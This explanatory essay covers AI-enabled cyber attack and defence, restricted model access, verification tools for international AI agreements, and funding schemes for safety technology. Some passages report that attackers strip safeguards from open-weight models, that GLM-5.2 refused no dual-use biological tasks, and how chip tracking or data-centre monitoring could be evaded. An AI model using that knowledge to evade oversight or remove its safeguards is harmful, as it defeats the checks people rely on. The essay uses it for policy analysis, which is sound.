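The best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, a few months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four months on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.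 AISI warns that these figures don't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that marked unusually large advances in April 2026.

Six and a half months is about 28 weeks. In that time defenders have to find the flaws, check them, write the fixes and install them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. The times for finding and checking in this table are invented:

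| Open-weight lag | Finding and checking | Writing the fix | Time left to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 28 weeks | 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 17 weeks (four months) | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 17 weeks | 20 weeks | 2 weeks | None, because the fix is 5 weeks late |

A hospital that needs 12 weeks to install a fix would finish in time only in the first case.

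Some software can be updated quickly. Mozilla, for example, can send a new version of Firefox to hundreds of millions of people over the internet. Power companies and hospitals are much slower because, according to a September 2026 post on jyn.dev, engineers may have to visit the equipment in person or update it in carefully planned stages so that the service never stops. Cybersecurity Dive adds that operators of critical infrastructure often run customised equipment on which they struggle to test fixes, and that they can't fix some of it at all.

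Publishing a fix can also endanger users who haven't installed it yet, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing full details of the flaw. That delay helps less if attackers can use a model to work out the details from the fix.

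### What defenders have found and repaired

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest to see whether AI could find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote fixes for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average, and a fix took about 45 minutes.

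The teams then had to adapt their systems to real software and make them write readable reports. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the third-placed team, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission to use it. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become free public software, so defenders did not get access first. This policy makes sense only if defenders gain more from free tools than attackers do.

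The AI companies have been more restrictive. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public because it thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. Mozilla was especially quick to fix the flaws it found. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

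Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in such software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, most without an outside check, and maintainers had released fixes for 629.

That is 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May, when a post on Openwall (2026) listed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. Since then maintainers have released about 100 fixes a month. At that rate they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms or duplicates and Anthropic probably misses some fixes. But nobody has counted how many users have installed the 629 fixes that maintainers have released.

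The main shortage is of people to review the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it can't check its findings as fast as its models produce them. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Maintainers also have to sort out which reports matter. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

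Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, and he judged Glasswing harshly after seven months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure covers only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every fix that maintainers are known to have released. The wider count rose by 208 over the same two months. Neither figure includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, and those fixes may be the larger part of the benefit.

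VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. The public data doesn't show which. This supports security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust it without releasing the details.

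OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. In August 2026 it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, and it released a successor in November. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits for the company's services. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company's two months of work with maintainers and security firms on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The group prepared protections before it announced the flaws. Two security firms had independently found one of the flaws, so attackers might have found it too if the work had taken much longer.

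Z.ai gave defenders a shorter head start, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic says fixing one serious flaw takes two weeks, so a head start of that length leaves no time to install the fix.

### The case for wide access

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions like these make people less safe. There are far more defenders than attackers, and defenders have more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so Saxe thinks AI helps them less than it helps defenders, who have a strong reason to adopt it because they have been losing. As evidence, he points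 out that criminals have for years had AI that can write convincing scam messages, but it hasn't transformed their operations.

He also doubts that restrictions keep much from attackers, who can download an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones, remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored. He expects them to avoid closed models, whose developers monitor users and block abuse. He would therefore give everyone access to the best closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he considers it more dangerous for the world's computers to depend on Chinese ones.

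Others share his doubts about restriction. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from this that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users.

The usual reply is that having many defenders helps only if they can act on what they find. A hospital has to install every important fix, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. The post on jyn.dev therefore favours restricting the strongest models to approved organisations and using the time gained to install fixes. It also opposes a complete ban, because that would take away defenders' best tools when they most need them. Saxe agrees about much of the practical work, and wants organisations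 to replace out-of-date software and require more than a password to log in, which would protect them even from some flaws that nobody has found.

Whether restricted or wide access is safer depends on how many more flaws defenders repair under wide access and how much misuse monitoring prevents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 100 serious flaws when a six-month window opens, and any that remain at the end stay open for another three months. Under restricted access, approved defenders repair 40 flaws, and attackers have no comparable model until the window closes. The other 60 flaws then add up to 180 flaw-months of exposure. Under wide access, defenders repair 70, so the exposure after the window is only 90 flaw-months. But an average of 65 flaws are open during the window, which gives attackers up to 390 flaw-months in which to misuse the model. Wide access is safer if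 monitoring prevents more than about 77% of that misuse. If wide access leads to only ten extra repairs instead of thirty, monitoring has to prevent more than 93%.

Nobody has published either number for a real model, but there is some evidence on the extra repairs. Maintainers of open-source software already have more reports than they can handle, so letting more people look for flaws may add few repairs there. Companies that own their code are better able to make repairs. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This supports Saxe's view, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flaws were serious.

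A developer could get better evidence by admitting a random half of qualified applicants to its programme and comparing how many fixes the two groups installed within six months. To judge the monitoring, investigators would need to record which model attackers used and whether its developer noticed the misuse. If most attackers use open-weight models, as Saxe expects, restricting closed ones provides very little protection.

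### Whether this could work in biology

A head start of six or seven months would be too short for most biological defences. Even for Covid-19, nine months passed between the first volunteer's injection and the first authorisation of a vaccine. A vaccine also has to be given to each person separately, whereas a software maintainer can write one fix for everyone to copy.

Open-weight models may not lag behind closed ones by the same amount in biology as in cybersecurity, but the lag does not seem long. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks too, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer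 sensitive biological questions than American models did.

DNA order screening is the best candidate for a short head start, because it runs on software. DNA suppliers could use a restricted model to look for gaps in their screening and fix them within weeks. Vaccine developers would need years, so AI developers would have to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities for much longer than they have restricted Mythos Preview. Saxe's objection is weaker here, because only a limited number of laboratories design vaccines or screening tools, and an AI developer could approve them individually, whereas almost every organisation has computers to defend. The restriction would still fail as soon as someone published the weights of an equally capable model, so it would need the cooperation of every leading AI developer, including those in China.

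## Technology for verifying and negotiating AI agreements

An American company has little reason to hold back a dangerous biological capability for years if a Chinese rival may be secretly developing the same one. Verification technology, tools that let one party check that another is keeping an agreement, could give the company a reason. Without such tools, countries may fail to reach an agreement they would all prefer to a race.

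In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan uses invented payoffs to show how imperfect monitoring could sustain an agreement. Two countries each get 2.5 if both pause AI development and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0. Suppose, however, that monitors might catch a cheat early enough for the other country to restart, which would leave both with 1.0. If the chance of that exceeds about 32%, cheating has a lower average payoff than keeping the agreement. Monitoring that catches only one cheat in three in time could therefore be enough. A government that thought one successful cheat would be a disaster would want a much higher chance of catching it.

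Verification tools also seem less likely than alignment research to speed up dangerous capabilities. A power meter in a data centre, for example, does not make the models running there more capable.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, those tools do not yet exist. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period on 12 September.

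Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed starting with evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries. Finally, he would seek as much agreement with authoritarian governments as the difficulty of verification allowed. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

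China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he thought it would let China catch up. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) suggest that China's position may change as its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Better monitoring would not settle every dispute. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The companies also haven't agreed what to limit, and inspectors can't check compliance with a rule until it is written. Leicht and Singer mention limits on models' capabilities, the allocation of compute, and the balance between serving customers and developing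 new systems.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

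### What an inspector would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers used their computers as they declared, that those uses followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, and even perfect monitoring of known data centres would not reveal a hidden one.

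Several methods could contribute. The times below are rough guesses that assume governments want the system and pay for it.

| Method | What it can detect | What it might reveal | Time until wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of new chips | Chips that go missing | Who owns how much compute, and where | 1–2 years |
| Satellites and power records | Large hidden data centres | Locations of other sensitive sites | Satellites already work for large sites |
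| Security features inside chips | Forbidden training or use | Models, data and code | 3–5 years or more |
| Devices attached to chips | Work that doesn't match what the owner declared | Models, data and code | 2–4 years |
| Inspectors | Tampering, extra chips, poor safety practices | Security arrangements and trade secrets | Months in a willing company, longer between countries |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Whatever the whistleblower knows | Months |

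### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest to count, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later check that random samples were where their owners said. The registry would be sensitive, but much less so than a model's weights. Rivals have shared sensitive information before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

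Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located data centres holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might go undetected if its owner tries hard to hide it. These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

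How much this matters depends on the agreement. A 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips, far too few for a satellite to find. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so an agreement meant to prevent that capability would have to cover smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden data centres to fail before the tracking of new chips does.

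### Chips that report or limit their own use

A chip's built-in security can ensure that the chip runs only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of which code and data produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted information without showing each other the information. With it, an inspector could test a rival's model and learn only whether the model passed. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

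Chips could also be designed to run only with a licence that has to be renewed. That would help against hidden data centres, since stolen chips would eventually stop working. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

These features are not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that on-chip metering and hardware enforcement are not yet good enough for governments to use.

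Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a chip after it leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It may be easier to wait for newer chips to outnumber the old ones. If the world's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and all new chips have a secure design, the new chips will provide about 94% of it after two years. The old chips will provide the other 6%, which could still be a lot of computing power.

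### Checking what a data centre computed

With separate devices, inspectors don't need to trust the chips. A network tap records samples of the data that chips send one another, and a power meter shows how heavily the chips are being used. Inspectors can then rerun random parts of a declared training run and check whether the results are similar. Some designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure device next to each chip to check its work or block what the rules forbid.

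Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner declares work that should take 5 million chip-hours, inspectors need an explanation for the other 2.2 million. The chips may have been idle or badly programmed, or they may have trained something else. A measurement error of 5% would hide the work of 500 chips in this data centre and 5,000 in one ten times as large.

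The recordings could expose a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose analysing them on a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the computers so that it could trust the results, and the inspected side would control everything that left the room so that little else could leak. Each side would also want to take apart some of the other's devices to look for hidden transmitters.

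Researchers are still developing this equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a data centre's traffic when the two sides have no processor that both trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the raw recordings, and the method does not address hidden data centres. Many of the other devices that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

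### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Human inspectors can start work before most of the hardware is ready. They can count chips, check seals and cameras, and have the power cut if they can't tell what a data centre is doing. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades accompanied by the host country's staff. But an inspector can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, so visits work best alongside the devices described above.

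The evaluators that Amodei proposes would have the same sort of access as employees, like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could notice that a company had skipped a safety test, which no power meter would show. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Such access suits an agreement within one country better than one between rival countries, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators read its leading laboratories' messages.

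Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the simplest method to introduce, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punished informants. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the violation. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 20 know, it is 18%. A hidden project that uses AI for most of its research may need very few people, so whistleblowing could become less reliable as the danger grows.

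Combining imperfect methods can make detection more likely. Two independent methods that each have a 20% chance of catching the same violation have a 36% chance together, which would be just enough in Gan's example. But cheats will study the methods too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which extends verification from large training runs to research itself, acknowledges that such work could guide evaders.

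### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan applies his takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, and it has less left to learn from them as it gets closer.

If both countries stop, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep adding computers. A follower that secretly restarts later can therefore catch up sooner. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before then, so both countries must pay for more intensive monitoring as the pause goes on:

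| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the start | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.0 times | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.4 times | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.7 times | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 0.70 |

After about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and the countries go back to racing. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until almost month 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts only about 11 months. If both countries promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors verify that too, the agreement lasts more than 25 months instead of 19.

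Closely matched countries have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement is possible between two such countries at Gan's original monitoring cost, but one is possible at half that cost.

The dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. That cost also covers only resources, although governments may mind the loss of secrets most. A leader that is overtaken may also still win the race. In one of his simulations, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and passes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after it restarts. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

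The general point is more convincing, and it favours building the tools before anyone needs them. A country that waits for a treaty before developing cheap monitoring may use up much of the pause doing so. A chip registry is especially urgent. If compute doubles every six months, starting the registry a year late leaves four times as much computing power outside it at the start. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and use them for defence before they spread, and don't expect it to hold back a capability forever.

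### AI that helps people negotiate

Parties to a negotiation often hide what they would accept. Suppose one government would agree to a pause of up to 18 months and another wants one of at least 12. Any length in between would suit both, but each may fear that admitting its limit will weaken its position. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI delegates that could each tell a neutral AI mediator what their side wants. The mediator would then propose a deal without disclosing either side's limits. Other AI systems might settle disputes about what an agreement meant, or check evidence that a party would not show its rival.

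Governments could not safely use such a mediator for an AI treaty today. Forethought concedes that the necessary security does not exist and that a party may still sometimes gain by lying to the mediator. It suggests practising on small matters first, such as setting an office's temperature.

Better coordination also helps people with bad aims. Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the public, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. A private channel that lets companies agree to slow down could also let them fix prices. Forethought still expects some of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because they would help everyone else organise against such groups. It seems safer to start with tools that require users to publish the final agreement than with tools that keep the whole deal secret.

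### What the nuclear test ban suggests

The history of nuclear testing bears on whether verification technology makes treaties possible or governments develop it once they want a treaty. In this case, interest in a treaty came before much of the technology. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring stations, together with inspections, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The United States then spent heavily on seismology, including a worldwide network of about 120 standard instruments.

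Verification technology still limited what governments could agree on. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That summer, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries and Britain negotiated a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in under two weeks. Each side could already detect most such tests from outside the other's territory. The ban left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers went on to hold more than a thousand of them.

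By the time countries adopted a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, seismology had improved greatly. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's tests. Even with good verification, the ban has still not taken legal effect, because several countries whose approval it requires, including the United States and China, have not been willing to ratify it.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good reason to develop AI verification before governments ask for it. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to verify. A crisis may make governments briefly willing to agree on AI, and they will probably limit the agreement to what they can check at the time. If that happened now, the United States and China might restrict large, visible data centres but leave out smaller ones.

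## Ways to fund risk-reducing technology

Until governments sign an AI treaty, there is hardly any market for devices that could verify compliance with one. A company that developed such a device with its own money might find no buyers. Even if it did, most of the benefit would go to people who had paid nothing.

As with DNA screening, a company that pays for AI safety measures gives most of the benefit to others, so each company is tempted to let the others pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe this problem in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm worldwide. A company that would suffer 2% of the harm saves only $20 million, so it won't pay. A country that would suffer 25% saves $250 million, so it would gain even if it paid the full cost. This is a reason to look to large governments first,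 though Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also make a race worse. IFP puts funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year.

Funders have several ways to pay for such work:

| Instrument | How it pays | What it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | In advance, for proposed work | Open-ended research by people with little money | The funder chooses badly, or pays for work that would have happened anyway |
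| Prize | Afterwards, to whoever meets a target | Clear targets that many teams could reach in different ways | Poor teams can't afford to enter, and nobody has to use the winning design |
| Advance market commitment | For each unit sold of a product that meets a standard | Products that a buyer can specify and that need costly factories | The standard or the price is wrong |
| Focused research organisation | A fixed budget for one team with one goal, usually for several years | Tools and datasets too big for a university group and unprofitable for a company | The goal becomes outdated, or nobody maintains the tool afterwards |
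| Government programme | Through a manager who funds several teams and can move money between them | Problems that need several kinds of work at once | The manager misjudges where the technology is going, or politicians lose interest |
| Subsidised compute | Free or cheap computer time | Researchers with ideas but few chips | The work also advances capabilities, or the chips are too few to matter |
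| Duty on developers | Companies spend a required share of their own money or compute | Research that needs their staff and unreleased models | Companies relabel other work as safety, or race harder |

A prize can reward a technology without getting it used. DARPA's contest for software repair paid its top three teams a total of $8.5 million, but the third-placed team still struggled to find users. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set standard. It addresses this weakness by paying only for units that someone takes.

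One focused research organisation was set up in 2023 to develop Lean, a free program that checks mathematical proofs. Academics earn little credit for maintaining software, and no company could make much money selling a free program. Lean can help people check an AI system's work, but AI developers also use it to train models in mathematics, which advances capabilities.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

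Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, explain the reasoning in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). A company has to build its factory before it negotiates a price, and once the factory exists, buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of production. Companies expect this, so they build too small a factory or none at all. A binding promise made beforehand removes that fear.

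The donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply some fraction of that for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, earned the same fraction of the fund. In 2010 Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. Kremer and his co-authors stress the importance of tying payment to capacity, because if the fund had paid a bonus on every dose instead, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

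By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is disputed how much of this would have happened without the scheme. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF), points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries lacked it because it was expensive. Versions that covered the strains common in those countries were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge. The final evaluation for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, found no evidence that it sped up the development of new vaccines.

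The evidence on delivery is better. Gavi also bought rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, without a commitment. In the countries it serves, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised at the slower pace. They accept that the comparison is not a proper counterfactual. Other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization also helped, and Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation summary* says nobody can attribute the result to the commitment alone.

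MSF also thinks the donors paid too much. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money, while the first manufacturer from a developing country, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020 and received 5%. Even so, there were shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Kremer and his co-authors reply that the price has to be high enough for companies to take part, which may be well above production cost, and that a refusal would be far worse than a generous price. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. But they concede that both companies kept supplying at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less at the start.

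The commitment therefore probably got an existing vaccine to children sooner, but there is little sign that it caused anyone to invent one. It is a more encouraging precedent for defences that already exist in small quantities, such as better air filters, than for those that nobody has designed.

### A commitment for a verification device

A similar promise for AI could work as follows, using invented numbers. Several governments want a sealed device that attaches to AI servers and detects undeclared training. They promise to buy the first 20,000 that meet a standard, at $6,000 each, for a total of $120 million. To qualify, a device must detect hidden work on 5% of a test cluster's chips in at least 95 of 100 blind trials, and raise a false alarm in no more than 5 of 100 trials with no hidden work. It must also withstand three months of attempts by hired specialists to make it give a false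 reading or leak the cluster's data.

Each device costs $2,000 to make, so a successful company earns $80 million above its production costs. Developing the device costs $30 million. A company with a 50% chance of success expects to earn $40 million, so it has reason to try. A company that privately knows its chance is 20% expects to earn $16 million and does not try, though it would have accepted a $30 million grant. If no device passes, the governments pay only for the tests.

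They pay an extra $10 million, in expectation, to avoid having to work out which company is better. Their expected cost with the better company is $60 million, compared with $50 million if they had given that company a grant and then bought the devices at cost.

If a second company competes with the same independent chance of success, and the two split the order when both succeed, each expects to earn only $30 million, which just covers its development costs. Kremer and his co-authors describe this as a general difficulty. Reserving money for later entrants may lower prices in the long run, but it weakens the incentive to be first when the product is still far from ready.

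A bigger problem is that data centres won't pay for a verification device unless a treaty requires one. Countries had to pay part of the price of the pneumococcal vaccine to get it, which also tested whether they wanted it. If the governments only topped up the price of devices that data centres bought, and the company thought a treaty had a 50% chance, its expected earnings would fall to $20 million and it would not start. The governments therefore have to promise to buy the devices whether or not there is a treaty. They could install them in their own data centres at first.

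All of this depends on the standard the device must meet. A company won't invest $30 million if officials can decide afterwards that its device isn't good enough, and the public loses $120 million if a useless device passes. The standard therefore has to be precise enough to enforce in court. But a company that knew every test in advance could design its device for those tests alone, so an independent laboratory should publish a fixed pass mark and keep the individual tests secret.

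Governments could promise $1 billion for an alignment method that makes superintelligence safe, but they would have no agreed test for deciding whether to pay. Given Ren and colleagues' findings, paying for scores on existing safety benchmarks would partly reward companies for building bigger models. A funder could pay for something narrower, such as finding hidden aims that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The researchers would know the right answer, but success may not carry over to aims that arise by accident. For now, grants suit most alignment research better, because a funder can pay for a promising idea without defining success beforehand.

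### What funders are paying for in 2026

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a grant scheme for this work. The British government's AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the fund. The organisers announced the first grants in February 2026, so there has been little time for results. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that month that a second round was planned, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

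The project also subsidises compute, with up to £5 million in cloud credits according to DIGIT. Spread evenly over 60 projects, that is about £83,000 each, enough to run about six advanced chips for a year if each chip costs £1.60 an hour. That is plenty for experiments on small models but far too little to train anything like a frontier model, so researchers who need to study the strongest models still depend on the companies that own them.

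ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has budgeted £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. The programme aims to let people rely on AI-written software and control systems by having the AI supply a mathematical proof that a separate program can check. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency originally hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. It now considers timely agreement less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all of the programme's money for tools but not all of its money for applications.

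IFP's Launch Sequence is a collection of proposals for others to carry out. One is a large Pentagon exercise in which some teams hide malicious behaviour in AI models and others try to find it. IFP argues that AI progress is path-dependent, and expects it to be fastest where training data is plentiful or little slow physical work is needed. Collecting data for a defensive use could therefore speed up its development, perhaps enough for it to arrive before the matching attack. IFP cites as a precedent the Human Genome Project, which published raw gene sequences and so helped prevent companies from taking out broad patents on them. The mechanism is plausible, but it works best when the data mainly helps defenders. Detailed measurements of dangerous viruses, for example, could also help attackers.

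Foundations usually offer smaller sums with fewer conditions. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. In 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, compute, and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

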